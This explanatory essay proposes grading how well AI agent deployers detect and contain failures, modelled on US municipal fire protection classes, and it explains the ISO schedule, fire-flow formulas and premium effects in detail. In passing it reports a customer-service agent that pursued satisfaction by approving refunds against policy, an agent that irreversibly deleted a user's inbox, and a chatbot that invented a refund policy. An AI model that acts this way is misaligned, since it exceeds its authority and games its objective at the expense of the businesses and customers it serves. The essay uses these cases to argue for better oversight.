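# Grading how well AI deployers detect and contain failures: lessons from municipal fire ratings

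## What would a protection grade for AI deployers be?

A protection grade is a score for how well a city or an organization can limit its losses once something has gone wrong. Property insurers in the United States have used such grades for more than a century. An inspecting body evaluates a city's fire department, water supply and alarm handling and combines the findings into a single class. Insurers consider that class when they price fire insurance for buildings in the city. In July 2026 a group of insurers, researchers and AI company staff suggested something similar for AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks such as placing orders, moving money or changing software with little or no human oversight. Such a grade would matter most to deployers, the organizations that use an AI system in their own work or services, whether they built it or rely on a model provider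 such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The July 2026 proposal

The suggestion comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Its 37 authors include people from the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, Stanford University, Anthropic and OpenAI. Those other than Trout, the corresponding author, do not necessarily endorse every claim. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies and insures AI agents, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The paper gives the rating idea only a few lines and mostly covers other parts of a future AI insurance market, such as shared incident data, policy wording and claims handling.

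In those lines Trout and colleagues write that "one can envision" a composite score for AI agents with four ingredients:

- how current the agent's guardrails are (the technical limits on what it can take in, put out or do)
- how robust the monitoring is
- how the agent performed in stress tests
- how well the organization's governance matches best practice

Their model is the Fire Suppression Rating Schedule (FSRS), which lists the items and points that determine US cities' fire grades. They also recommend that advisory bodies write standardized rating schedules for agents, citing the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which runs the FSRS, as an example.

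The proposal has no weights for the four ingredients and no thresholds between a good score and a bad one. ISO or a similar body would write the schedule, but Trout and colleagues do not settle who would visit a company and apply it. It is also unclear whether the grade would apply to each installation of an agent or to the whole organization. A bank with forty agents could receive forty grades or just one, because guardrails, monitoring and test results are specific to one agent in one installation, while governance belongs to the organization.

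The four ingredients also leave out containment, which means stopping a failure and limiting its spread and cost. Trout and colleagues cover it in a separate chapter on claims. While an agent is still causing harm, they write, someone has to identify the failure, isolate the system or roll it back to a safe state, and put in a fix. They call this capability "nascent" and expect insurers to keep specialist firms on call for it, as cyber insurers already do. A grade modeled on the fire grade would therefore have to include containment, the equivalent of putting out the fire.

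The argument for copying the fire schedule is also weaker than it looks. Trout and colleagues write that insurers give discounts for good grades "because the schedules work", and as evidence they cite a National Institute of Building Sciences finding that adopting updated building codes yields $11 in benefits for each $1 of cost. That finding is about the effect of adopting codes, not of grading cities, and it has no bearing on fire departments.

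### How the fire grade works

ISO is an advisory body to US insurers and now part of the data company Verisk. Its field representatives review a community's protection against fire and score it under the FSRS. As the Texas Department of Insurance explains, ISO converts the score into a Public Protection Classification from 1 to 10. A score of 90 or more gives class 1, and the class number rises by one for each ten-point drop in the score. A community with fewer than 10 points is in class 10, below the minimum for recognition. In Texas a state officer checks each new classification before ISO may publish it. According to Verisk's *How the PPC Program Works*, the company collects information on more than 39,000 fire protection areas, and most US insurers of homes and business property use the classes. ISO does not set premiums. Each insurer uses its own loss experience to decide how much a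 class affects its premiums, so the same improvement can save one homeowner more than a neighbor with a different insurer.

A city earns its fire protection class, but the owners of its buildings pay the premiums. A deployer would usually both do the work of improving its grade and get any discount, which ought to make its incentive more direct than a city council's.

### A refund agent goes wrong

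Amla (2026), in *How to tackle agentic drift and build trust at scale*, mentions a customer-service agent that began approving refunds against company policy. TinyFish, a vendor's publication, describes what seems to be the same case in more detail and attributes it to an IBM vice president. A customer received a refund and left a positive review. The agent, whose objective was customer satisfaction, started granting refunds freely, and more good reviews followed. Satisfaction figures rose, and the monitoring showed nothing wrong. The story is second-hand and comes from people with products to sell, so it works better as an illustration than as evidence.

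An example with invented numbers illustrates what a protection grade would measure. Suppose two retailers run the same agent on the same model, and at each one the agent starts approving 200 wrong refunds a day at $60 apiece, a loss of $12,000 a day. The first retailer compares each day's refunds with its written policy, and an employee on call has the authority to switch the agent off. It loses one day's refunds, or $12,000. The second finds the problem when it closes its books after thirty days and loses $360,000.

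Insurers multiply the frequency of a kind of loss by its severity, or average cost, to get the expected loss. If this failure has a one-in-five chance of happening at each retailer in a given year, the expected annual loss is $2,400 at the first and $72,000 at the second. The difference comes entirely from what each retailer does after the failure begins.

A deployer can also detect a failure quickly but contain it slowly. A third retailer might notice the wrong refunds within a day but need four more days to find a manager willing to suspend the agent and move its customers to human staff. It would lose $60,000, most of it after it had noticed the problem. For some failures, speed hardly helps. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li recounts how an agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of a director at Meta, which Li calls immediate and irreversible. The deployer has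 to arrange containment for such actions in advance, through backups, permissions, or a delay before they take effect.

Whoever writes the schedule should be wary of awarding points just for having dashboards. The company in the original anecdote had monitoring and would have earned those points, even though nobody was comparing the refunds with the refund policy.

### Model scores, certificates and forecasts

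All three retailers would get the same result if an insurer looked only at the model's safety score. Such scores usually come from benchmarks, which are standardized sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. Trout and colleagues consider benchmarks useful for triage and for spotting trends, but less useful for pricing a particular deployment. They point out that two systems built on the same model can fail in very different ways, depending on their guardrails, their instructions, the data they can look up and the setting in which they work.

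*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) argues that insurers cannot price an agent's liability from the identity of the model, because the same model produces different losses for different customers, tasks and assets. It proposes pricing individual episodes of work from the record of what the agent did. This counts against model scores, and it is also a problem for a company-wide grade. A retailer may monitor its refund agent closely and its purchasing agent not at all, and a single grade would average the two. Fire grades are similarly coarse, but insurers accept this because they use them alongside facts about the individual building. An AI grade would presumably need to be used alongside facts about what the agent does, how much it does, and what it has access to.

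A certificate also differs from a grade in that it is pass or fail, and so only sets a floor. In fire protection, Underwriters Laboratories, which property insurers founded in 1894, tests and certifies products such as sprinklers and electrical equipment, while ISO sorts whole communities into ten classes. Trout and colleagues describe two certified agents with the same model and the same guardrails, one trading securities for a brokerage and the other summarizing internal documents for a law firm. Both pass, but an insurer would be foolish to charge them the same. Those agents differ in what is at stake, but certified companies can also differ in how well they would cope with a failure. If the standard requires a written incident plan, a retailer that rehearses its plan every month and one that filed it away both have the certificate. A company that has passed also gains nothing more by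 improving, whereas a graded system usually has another class to reach.

Still, certification and rating can share evidence. An auditor who certifies an agent collects test results and documents, and Trout and colleagues want standards written so that raters can also use this material.

A protection grade concerns how much a company will lose once its agent has begun to fail, not how often the agent will fail. A company whose agent fails often could still earn a good grade, just as a city with many fires can have an excellent fire department. To forecast how often an agent will fail, Trout and colleagues would use performance evaluations, which test a particular system on the tasks it will really face. An evaluator might run the refund agent through several thousand realistic requests and count the wrong approvals. The result would resemble an actuary's table of failure rates, except that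 it would come from simulation instead of past claims.

Even city fire ratings do not fully separate prevention from protection. The FSRS reserves up to 5.5 of its 105.5 points for community risk reduction, which includes work to prevent fires, but ISO grades the adoption and enforcement of building codes under a separate schedule. The composite score that Trout and colleagues sketch would mix prevention and protection much more thoroughly. Guardrails alone can serve either purpose. A filter that rejects refund requests without a receipt makes wrong refunds rarer, while a rule that sends every refund to a human once the day's total passes $5,000 limits the loss after a failure has begun. A company could therefore earn a high composite score because its agent seldom fails, even if it could not contain a failure.

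Chaos testing, one of the tests that Trout and colleagues recommend, comes closer to what a protection grade needs. Engineers deliberately introduce a fault and watch the response. They might corrupt one agent's output to see whether the rest of the system contains the error or passes it on. The retailer could plant wrong refunds in a test copy of its system and time how long somebody takes to stop them.

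### Why an insurer would want the grade

An insurer charges a premium, the price of insurance for a set period, usually a year. Across many customers, premiums have to cover expected losses, the insurer's costs, its profit and a margin for bad years. Underwriting is deciding whether to insure an applicant, on what terms and at what price. Trout and colleagues would have underwriters ask whether an AI agent only recommends actions or also executes them, who in the company answers for it, and whether the company has incident logs, response plans and evidence that it can roll a system back. Several of these questions already concern detection and containment. Insurers usually ask them in a yearly questionnaire, which applicants often answer incorrectly, through misunderstanding or on purpose.

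Underwriters may also be too trusting. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one business in five reported having a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so the gap between their results is only suggestive. But an inspector's grade would at least be based on an actual check rather than an impression.

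Without such information, an insurer runs into adverse selection. Suppose it knows only that the first two retailers use the same agent at the same scale. It might charge both the average of their expected losses, $37,200, plus its costs. The careful retailer declines because its expected loss is only $2,400, while the careless one accepts. The insurer now collects about $37,200 a year against an expected loss of $72,000, and if it raises the price, it drives away any careful customers who remain. A grade that separated the two retailers would let the insurer offer each a price it could accept.

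Moral hazard arises after the sale, because once an insurer bears the cost of wrong refunds, the careful retailer has less reason to pay someone to check them every day. Insurers commonly respond with a deductible, an amount the policyholder must pay before the insurance does. A grade could also help, but only if the grader reinspects, because a retailer that earned its discount in January and dropped the daily check in February would keep the discount until the next inspection. Trout and colleagues want technical tests repeated regularly because models and the known ways of attacking them change from month to month.

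### The owner's loss and harm to others

Property insurance pays for the owner's own loss, such as a warehouse that burns down. Liability insurance pays when the policyholder has harmed someone else and owes compensation, and it typically covers the legal defense too. Insurers use the term "first-party cover" for insurance against any loss to the policyholder itself, whether or not the loss involves a building.

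A refund agent can cause either first-party or third-party losses. When it gives away the retailer's money, the retailer suffers a first-party loss. Air Canada had a third-party loss when its chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that did not exist. The airline was liable for the chatbot's statement and had to honor the invented discount.

Fire grades belong almost entirely to the first kind of insurance. The examples in Verisk's *How Does PPC Information Affect Individual Insurance Policies?* are homeowners, mobile home, fine arts and commercial property cover. A building's owner has a strong reason to detect a fire, but the incentive is weaker when the harm falls on others. If the agent wrongly refuses refunds, the customers bear the loss, and most of them may never complain or sue. The retailer saves money until someone notices. A grade meant for liability insurance would therefore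 have to give a deployer credit for finding harm that might otherwise have cost it nothing.

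## How are cities graded for fire protection?

American insurers began to grade cities because one fire could destroy a large part of a city. The 1904 Baltimore fire consumed 1,526 buildings across more than 70 blocks, according to ISO's *Origins of Public Protection Grading*. Insurers with policies on many of those buildings had to pay for all of them at once. This is accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at the same time. An insurer cannot judge that risk by looking at each building separately, because the city's water mains and fire crews help determine whether a fire spreads from one building to the rest of the block.

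After the Baltimore fire and several other large fires, the National Board of Fire Underwriters (NBFU), an insurers' body founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect cities and assess how badly they might burn. According to ISO, the grading of cities began in 1909. In 1916, the NBFU introduced a national schedule that converted the engineers' findings into a number.

### The 1916 schedule

An NBFU engineer gave a city penalty points, called deficiency points, for everything that fell short of the schedule's standards. A perfect city would have had none, and the worst possible city 5,000. The Tax Foundation's *A Civic Guide to Economy in Municipal Government*, written after the NBFU modified the schedule in 1942, lists seven factors:

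| Factor | Maximum deficiency points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Water supply | 1,700 | 34% |
| Fire department | 1,500 | 30% |
| Structural conditions | 700 | 14% |
| Fire alarm | 550 | 11% |
| Fire prevention | 300 | 6% |
| Building laws | 200 | 4% |
| Police | 50 | 1% |

The engineers also took account of the climate and of divergence, meaning a gap in quality between the water supply and the fire department.

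Each class covered 500 points. A city with 2,010 deficiency points was in Class 5, which ran from 2,001 to 2,500, and could move up to Class 4 by removing ten points. A city with 2,490 points was also in Class 5 but had to remove 490 to reach Class 4. The value of a repair therefore depended heavily on how close the city was to a boundary.

The NBFU designed the schedule around large fires because, by its figures, 1 or 2 percent of a city's fires, mostly in industrial and commercial districts, caused between 50 and 75 percent of its fire losses. It based its standards on what a city would need to fight a major fire in its most valuable district at a dangerous time of year. Few cities could afford that. When the Tax Foundation wrote its guide, no city had reached Class 1 and only a few were in Class 2, while nearly three-quarters of those with more than 30,000 people were in Class 3 or 4.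 Because most of these larger cities fell into two classes, the ten-class scale did little to help insurers tell them apart.

### From penalties to credits

Insurers' rating organizations combined in 1971 to form ISO, which then took over grading cities. In 1980 it replaced the deficiency points with the FSRS, under which a city starts at zero and earns credit. ISO filed a major revision in December 2012. Most states approved it, according to Verisk, and it took effect on or after July 1, 2013.

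That edition is still the newest that ISO sells, and ISO's *Fire Suppression Rating Schedule (FSRS) Overview* gives the same total of 105.5 points as the 2012 filing. In July 2014 ISO changed the classes it assigns to properties far from a hydrant or a fire station, but not the way it counts a city's points. States can add small variations. Texas, for instance, gives an additional point for an engine with a compressed-air foam system. Another change may be coming, as Verisk (2026) and the National Association of State Fire Marshals announced in July that they would work on reflecting verified sprinkler protection more consistently in fire grading. So far the plan is to collect and share inspection data, and it adds no new points.

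The change in what ISO counts matters more than the switch from penalties to credits, which makes no difference by itself because a city that misses 20 points out of 100 has earned 80. Under the 1916 schedule, a city full of old wooden buildings could get up to 700 deficiency points for structural conditions that its council might have needed decades to fix. The FSRS has no such item. Hazardous buildings raise the amount of water and the number of fire engines that the city needs, and ISO compares what the city has with what it needs.

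ISO also shifted its focus away from the large city-center fires that had worried the NBFU. The FSRS now mostly grades the response to an ordinary fire in a small or medium-sized building. It covers the first alarm, meaning the crews and equipment that a city sends when someone first reports a building fire. ISO's *Public Protection Classification (PPC) Summary Report* (2015) for Napoleon Township, Michigan, explains that the company does not consider multiple alarms, simultaneous incidents or the safety of people in the building.

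The two scales run in opposite directions but have the same ten classes:

| Class | Deficiency points (1916 schedule) | Credit points (FSRS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–500 | 90 or more |
| 2 | 501–1,000 | 80–89.99 |
| 3 | 1,001–1,500 | 70–79.99 |
| 4 | 1,501–2,000 | 60–69.99 |
| 5 | 2,001–2,500 | 50–59.99 |
| 6 | 2,501–3,000 | 40–49.99 |
| 7 | 3,001–3,500 | 30–39.99 |
| 8 | 3,501–4,000 | 20–29.99 |
| 9 | 4,001–4,500 | 10–19.99 |
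| 10 | 4,501 or more | below 10 |

Class 1 is no longer out of reach. ISO counted 132 communities in it in 2015.

### How much water a building needs

Much of the grading depends on an estimate called the needed fire flow. This is the rate of water supply, in gallons per minute (gpm), that ISO considers necessary to fight a major fire in a particular building. ISO works it out for selected buildings across the city, beginning with their construction and size. The formula in ISO's *Fire Suppression Rating Schedule* (2012) is

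C = 18F√A

Here C is the flow due to the building itself, and A is its effective area in square feet, which is the floor area adjusted for features such as height and dividing walls. F is a coefficient for the type of construction. It is 1.5 for wood frame, 1.0 for joisted masonry (brick or stone outer walls with wooden floors and roof), 0.8 for non-combustible buildings and 0.6 for fire-resistive ones.

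For a joisted masonry building of 10,000 square feet, C is 18 × 1.0 × √10,000, or 1,800 gpm, which ISO rounds to 1,750, the nearest multiple of 250. The rounded figure is 2,750 gpm for a wood-frame building of the same size and 1,000 gpm for a fire-resistive one. Because of the square root, a building four times as large needs only about twice as much water.

What is inside the building also matters, and so do the neighbors. Verisk's *ISO Public Protection Classification (PPC)* (2019), a presentation for Texas firefighters, has the full formula:

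Needed fire flow = C × O × (1 + X + P)

O is the occupancy factor, which ranges from 0.75 for contents that do not burn to 1.25 for contents that burn rapidly. X depends on how close other buildings are and how they are built, and P depends on any openings or passages that connect them to the building. Together, X and P can add at most 60 percent.

North Carolina's Office of State Fire Marshal (OSFM) grades the state's fire departments with the FSRS. Its handout, *How Does the Fire Department Rating Benefit for the Community?*, sorts businesses by how easily their contents burn, giving offices a factor of 0.85 and paint stores 1.25. With these factors, the masonry building needs 1,500 gpm after rounding if it stands alone and contains offices. It needs 2,250 gpm if it contains a paint store instead, and 3,500 gpm with the maximum addition for neighboring buildings. For most small houses,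 ISO skips the formula and uses the distance to the next building. The needed flow ranges from 500 gpm where the gap is more than 30 feet to 1,500 gpm where it is 10 feet or less.

ISO then lists the needed fire flows for the whole city and takes the fifth highest, up to a limit of 3,500 gpm, as the city's basic fire flow. Using the fifth highest means that a town with one huge mill does not have to equip its whole fire department for the mill. The basic fire flow determines how much pumping capacity the city should have and the minimum number of engines. The minimum is one engine for up to 1,000 gpm, two for 1,250 to 2,500 gpm, and three for 3,000 gpm or more. A city may need more engines to cover its area.

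### How a city earns its points

The four parts of the FSRS have very different weights:

| Part | Items and maximum points | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency communications | Call takers 4, emergency reporting 3, dispatch circuits 3 | 10 |
| Fire department | Personnel 15, deployment 10, training 9, engine companies 6, ladder and service companies 4, pump capacity 3, operating procedures 2, reserve engines 0.5, reserve ladder and service trucks 0.5 | 50 |
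| Water supply | Supply system 30, hydrant inspection and flow testing 7, hydrant size and type 3 | 40 |
| Community risk reduction | Fire prevention codes 2.2, public education 2.2, fire investigation 1.1 | 5.5 |

**Communications.** These points cover the time from an emergency call until crews get the alarm. For emergency reporting, ISO assesses equipment, including whether the 911 center can locate mobile callers. Call takers earn points for their training and for using a set list of questions, and 1.6 of their 4 points depend on how quickly they answer calls and pass them on. The dispatch circuits, which carry the alarm to fire stations, are worth 3 points. The *FSRS Relative Point Value Guide* (2018) from the Property Insurance Association of Louisiana (PIAL) splits these into 1.2 for the circuits themselves, 0.9 for emergency power, and 0.9 for automatic monitoring that detects circuit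 faults.

The speed requirements come from the National Fire Protection Association. ISO always applies the latest edition of the association's standards, so the requirements can change without any amendment to the FSRS. In the Napoleon report, ISO describes a standard that calls for a center to process 90 percent of alarms within 60 seconds. Verisk's 2019 presentation gives the requirement as 80 percent in the same time.

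All of this concerns fires that someone has already reported. A city loses no communications points if its fires burn unnoticed for an hour before anybody calls. Delays in noticing the problem accounted for most of the difference in losses between the retailers in the refund example, so a schedule for AI could not copy this part unchanged.

Personnel counts for more than any other item in the fire department part of the grade. ISO averages the number of firefighters on duty over a year, allowing for vacations and sick leave. It counts an on-call firefighter, such as a volunteer who responds from home, as one-third of a firefighter on duty, because on-call firefighters take time to reach the fire. A department with four firefighters on duty and six volunteers who regularly respond therefore has a strength of six. A police officer who also fights fires counts as half. ISO limits the credit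 to 12 people for each engine or ladder company, because only so many people can work usefully with one truck.

The 10 points for deployment depend on how much of a city's built-up area is close to a fire station. The city earns up to 6 points for the share of that area within 1.5 road miles of an engine, and up to 4 points for the share within 2.5 miles of a ladder or service truck. (A service truck carries tools for jobs like forcing doors and clearing smoke.) If 70 percent of the area is close enough to an engine and 80 percent to a ladder or service truck, the city earns 4.2 plus 3.2, or 7.4 points.

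A city can also use its dispatch records to show how fast its crews arrive. Verisk's presentation gives limits of 320 seconds for the first engine and 560 seconds for the full response, including 80 seconds for the crew to get moving. PIAL gives the city the better of the two results. This is one of the few parts of the grading where ISO may measure actual performance in emergencies instead of equipment, staffing and preparation.

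For full training credit, each firefighter needs 16 hours of company training a month and 18 hours a year at a training site with a building for live fires, a drill tower and at least two acres of ground. Departments also get up to 1.08 points for touring every commercial, industrial and institutional building annually, so that crews know the layouts before they have to enter the buildings in smoke.

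ISO scores the equipment on each engine against a list worth 600 points. A yearly pump test is worth 100 points, the same as a large mounted water nozzle, while each electric hand light is worth 2. A department that tests its pumps every two years gets 75 points for testing, and one that waits five years gets none. These points are scaled down heavily in the final score. For a town that needs a single engine, one hand light is worth 0.02 points, according to PIAL.

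Help from a neighboring department counts only if it is arranged in advance. The neighbor's engine must usually respond automatically to the first report of every building fire, not just when the first crews ask for help. ISO multiplies the engine's value by a factor of up to 1.0. The largest part of the factor, 0.35, is for joint training every three months, and the rest is for shared dispatching, compatible radios and common procedures. If the factor is below 0.40, ISO gives no credit.

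To award the 30 points for water supply, ISO visits representative locations and compares the available water with the needed fire flow. The water may run short in three places: the supply works (reservoirs, treatment plants and pumps), the mains under the street, or the hydrants. ISO credits the lowest of the three capacities, up to the needed fire flow.

Suppose the masonry building needs 1,750 gpm. The supply works can deliver 3,000 gpm, the mains 1,400, and two hydrants within 1,000 feet can together provide 3,000. ISO credits 1,400 gpm, the lowest of the three. If this were the only test location, the city would earn 1,400 ÷ 1,750 × 30, or 24 points. Doubling the size of its reservoir would not raise the score, because the water would still have to pass through the same mains. When there are several test locations, ISO compares the total credited flow with the total needed flow.

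ISO also credits stored water at the level a tank normally falls to during the day, so a 150,000-gallon tank that normally drops to 80 percent counts as 120,000 gallons. The remaining water points are for the hydrants and for inspecting and testing them. For full credit, a city must inspect its hydrants every year and flow-test every part of the system at least once every five years.

**Community risk reduction.** The 5.5 points for prevention work are a bonus, because the other three parts add up to 100 and Class 1 begins at 90. ISO says it wanted to recognize prevention without penalizing communities that do little of it. A city can earn these points by enforcing an up-to-date fire code, teaching fire safety in schools and investigating the causes of fires. In all four parts, ISO gives full credit only for what the city can document.

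### The deduction for imbalance

A strong fire department is of limited use without water, and a good water supply is of limited use without enough firefighters. ISO therefore subtracts points for divergence. The formula in Verisk's presentation amounts to

Divergence = 0.5 × |water − 0.8 × fire department|

The vertical bars mean that ISO ignores the sign of the difference and makes a deduction whichever side is weaker. The factor of 0.8 puts the two scores on the same scale, since a perfect water supply gets 40 points and a perfect fire department gets 50. The deduction is zero when the water score is 80 percent of the fire department score.

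Napoleon Township's 2015 results confirm the formula. The township earned 24.01 points for its fire department and 16.83 for water. Eighty percent of 24.01 is 19.21, which is 2.38 more than the water score, and half of that is 1.19, the deduction ISO made. Another 6.50 points for communications and 0.53 for risk reduction brought the township's total to 46.68, which put it in Class 6.

Divergence can cost a city a class. Imagine one with the following scores:

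- communications: 8
- fire department: 35
- water supply: 36
- community risk reduction: 4

They add up to 83, enough for Class 2. But 80 percent of the fire department score is 28, which is 8 points below the water score, so ISO subtracts 4. The city ends up with 79 points, which puts it in Class 3.

The rule also changes how much each improvement raises a city's score. In this city, another point for the fire department adds 1 to the sum and reduces the deduction by 0.4, for a net gain of 1.4. Another point for water adds 1 but increases the deduction by 0.5, for a net gain of 0.5. To get back to 80 points, the city needs about 0.7 more points for its fire department or 2 more for water. In a city where water is the weaker side, another point for water raises the score by 1.5, and another point for the fire department raises it by 0.6.

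Napoleon was in that position, 3.32 points short of Class 5. It could have closed the gap by earning about 2.2 more points for water or about 5.5 more for the fire department. The township had earned only 0.13 of the 7 points for inspecting and testing hydrants, so it could have reached Class 5 by checking its existing hydrants, without increasing its water supply.

The deduction is fairly mild, and it depends only on the gap between the water and fire department scores. A city with perfect scores in the other three parts and no points for communications would have no divergence and would get 95.5 points, enough for Class 1, even though its crews might hear about fires late. The equivalent weakness for AI deployers would be poor detection, which a schedule that copied this formula unchanged would hardly penalize.

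### Minimum requirements

ISO sets minimum requirements that a community has to meet whatever its score, because the score alone would sometimes produce absurd results. For example, a community with full marks for communications, its fire department and prevention but no usable water would have 65.5 points before the deduction for divergence and 45.5 after it, which is enough for Class 6.

To get anything better than Class 10, a community needs a legally organized fire department with someone in charge and a defined territory. The firefighters must have at least three hours of training every three months, and alarms must reach them without delay. The department also needs at least one proper fire truck and somewhere to keep it out of the weather, with heating if the area gets freezing temperatures. Further requirements depend on the class:

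| Requirement | Class 8 or better | Class 8B | Class 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters responding to every reported building fire | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Minimum pump capacity | 750 gpm | 750 gpm | 250 gpm |
| Minimum water | 250 gpm for 2 hours | 200 gpm for 20 minutes | 500 gallons in total |

The water for Class 8 or better must be available on top of the community's highest daily consumption. The fire department may deliver it by tanker or long hose instead of hydrants, as long as the flow starts within five minutes of the first engine's arrival and continues for the full two hours.

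Class 8B is for communities that have a good fire department but lack that much water. Some have compensated with better equipment, training and alarm systems, according to ISO's *Minimum Criteria for Class 8B*. To qualify, a community needs at least 4 of the 10 communications points and 24 hours of training a year for each firefighter. The imaginary place with a perfect fire department could get Class 8B if it could deliver 200 gpm for 20 minutes, but not Class 6.

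To qualify for Class 9, a department needs at least 100 of the 114 points on ISO's short checklist of records and equipment. It can lack a few small tools and still qualify. But a two-way radio is worth 16 points, so a department without one scores at most 98 and stays in Class 10.

### One fire department, several classes

An insurer may use a different class for a building than the city's main class, because a fire department cannot protect every address equally well. Many communities have a split classification, such as 5/5X. Class 5 applies to buildings within five road miles of a fire station and 1,000 feet of a hydrant or another recognized water source. Buildings close enough to the station but too far from water get 5X. ISO uses Y instead of X if the area would otherwise be 8B.

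Before July 2014, ISO put buildings without nearby water in Class 9 or 8B, as if they had only the most basic fire department. ISO says it changed this after finding that these buildings had smaller losses than buildings in communities that were entirely in those classes. Buildings more than five road miles from a station are in Class 10, except those between five and seven miles away with water within 1,000 feet, which are in Class 10W.

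The fire department in Murphy, North Carolina, covers two districts. After a state inspection in 2026, the town district improved from Class 3 to Class 2 and the rural district from Class 4 to Class 3, according to Cherokee Scout's *Murphy FD insurance rating improves* (2026). The department has two grades because insurers care about the protection that reaches a particular place. A bank with forty AI agents could be in a similar position if one response team monitored them all but could shut down only some of them quickly.

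ISO separately grades large buildings, those with a needed fire flow above 3,500 gpm. It calculates one credit out of 100 for the fire companies available to the building and another for its water supply. It then subtracts the lower credit from 100, divides the result by 10 and rounds up to get the building's class.

For a warehouse that needs 5,000 gpm, ISO would look for five engine companies, two ladder companies and enough water for four hours. If the warehouse gets a credit of 80 for fire companies but only 45 for water, the calculation is (100 − 45) ÷ 10, or 5.5, which ISO rounds up to Class 6. The warehouse stays in Class 6 even if the city around it is in Class 3. If the calculation produced a better class than the city's, ISO would use the city's class.

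Good fire crews can make up for much of a poor water supply in a city's overall grade, though not at all for a large building. The divergence rule removes only part of the benefit to the city's grade.

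## What did cities do to improve their grades, and what did they gain?

When a city reaches a better class, how much its residents and businesses save depends on its previous class, the kind of building and the insurer.

### How a class changes a premium

Insurers usually convert the fire class into a factor and multiply it by others to set the premium. In 2000, the Texas Department of Insurance gave a worked example for a brick-veneer house in a Class 6 area. The base premium of $222 is multiplied by 1.100 for the fire class and type of construction, which gives $244.20, and then by 4.886 for the amount of insurance, which gives $1,193. The insurer then adds 5 percent, for a total of $1,253. If a better class cut the first factor by 5 percent, the premium would also fall by 5 percent, or about $63.

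The owner in this example also qualifies for 12 percent off because the house has an alarm connected to a monitoring station. That is more than any single step between classes was worth for a brick-veneer house in Texas. The steps ranged from 1.5 to 9 percent, according to the Texas Department of Insurance's *Questions and Answers About the Public Protection Classification (PPC) System*, and a house in Class 10 cost 39 percent more to insure than the same house in Class 1. These figures applied only to insurers whose rates the state regulated. Other insurers, which had about 80 percent of the homeowners market, could use the classes differently.

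The same improvement can be worth far more for one type of building than another. In 1998 Texas arranged for 72 communities awaiting inspection to have a temporary Class 7 rating instead of Class 9. This made rates 29 percent lower for wood-frame houses, but only 6.5 percent lower for brick veneer. Insurance Journal (2002) reported that Mississippi's insurance commissioner listed construction, occupancy, private protection and the danger from adjacent buildings as further factors for individual properties.

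Examples from Mississippi also show that the discounts shrink as a community's rating improves. When a new station moved part of Lowndes County from Class 10 to Class 8, the county's fire administrator expected home premiums to fall by about 35 percent, according to The Commercial Dispatch's *New fire station helps lower insurance rates in Lowndes District 5*. In the town of Artesia, a move from Class 9 to Class 8 was worth about 8 percent, according to The Commercial Dispatch's *Fire protection rating in Artesia improves* (2017). Jackson County officials expected 5 to 10 percent for a move from Class 8 to 7 and only 2 to 3 percent for 7 to 6, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurance Costs to Decrease in Mississippi County After Fire Ratings Lowered* (2015). These are local officials' forecasts, and they are not entirely consistent, since in August 2026 Lee County officials expected only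 25 to 30 percent for a move from Class 10 all the way to Class 7, according to FireRescue1's *New Miss. fire district lowers rating, cuts homeowners’ insurance costs* (2026).

Beyond a certain point, a better class may save a homeowner nothing. Causey, North Carolina's insurance commissioner, writes in *Fire ratings affect homeowners' insurance premiums* that going from Class 6 to Class 5 or better does not usually lower a home premium by much. The Tax Foundation reported almost the same threshold in the 1940s, when base rates for residential districts seldom fell after a city had reached Class 6. Businesses, however, save an average of 8.5 percent for each class, all the way to Class 1, according to Causey. If those reductions compound, a business would pay about 36 percent less in Class 1 than in Class 6.

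Insurers may have a good reason for treating homes this way. The actuarial paper *Fire Protection Classification of Homeowners Insurance* reports that ISO's classes separated protected communities from unprotected ones effectively but were less effective at sorting the protected communities. Some insurers still charge homeowners different premiums for classes near the top of the scale. When Atlanta was about to drop from Class 2 to Class 4 in 2009, Georgia's insurance commissioner warned that home premiums could rise 10 percent, according to Insurance Journal's *Atlanta Fire Department Cuts Could Spark Higher Insurance Rates* (2009).

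Beverly Hills, California, got a more typical result for a wealthy city when it moved from Class 2 to Class 1 in 1989. The new class did not affect proposed rates for single-family homes or for buildings with sprinklers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Insurance Panel Rates Beverly Hills ‘Class 1’ in Fire Protection Services*, a local broker guessed that it might lower premiums on other buildings by 5 or 10 percent. The broker thought that other factors, chiefly a state ballot measure on insurance rates, could move premiums by 20 percent in either direction. When Lincoln, Nebraska, made the same move in 2026, its fire department promised only "potential savings" that would depend on the insurer and the policy, according to Stanton (2026), *Lincoln Fire and Rescue Earns Top National Fire Rating*.

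An AI grading schedule with ten classes would have the same weakness if insurers charged only three or four different prices. A retailer that could move up a class by rehearsing how to shut down its refund agent would have no financial reason to rehearse if insurers charged both classes the same price.

### What cities bought

Insurers were offering cities lower premiums in return for better fire protection before the national schedule existed. In August 1910, the Board of Fire Underwriters of the Pacific wrote to the mayor of Ogden, Utah, that it was recommending a rate reduction to its executive committee. The letter was printed under the headline *Vote for Bonds Means Reduction of Fire Insurance Rates in Ogden City* (1910), although the committee had not yet approved the reduction.

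Water supply was often the largest expense. Walling (1919), in *Water Works Improvements and Fire Insurance Rates*, told waterworks managers what Iowa towns needed for a good classification. A town that relied on gravity had to store at least 30 days of average household consumption. If it used pumps with a reservoir or standpipe, their combined capacity had to be twice the sum of the highest daily consumption and the estimated fire flow. Because these requirements rose with consumption, a growing town could fall short of them even if it maintained its waterworks well.

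New Zealand's insurers also graded towns, and councils there openly argued for improvements on financial grounds. In 1928 the borough engineer of Hamilton proposed borrowing £36,000 to triple the town's water storage to 1.5 million gallons. According to the Auckland Star (1928), he expected insurers to raise the town from class F to class C, and premiums to fall by far more than water charges would rise. Premium reductions could be slow to arrive. After Palmerston North connected a new well to its mains, the insurers insisted on an inspection before they would consider the reduction they had long promised, according to *Water Pressure and Insurance Premiums*, a 1931 newspaper report.

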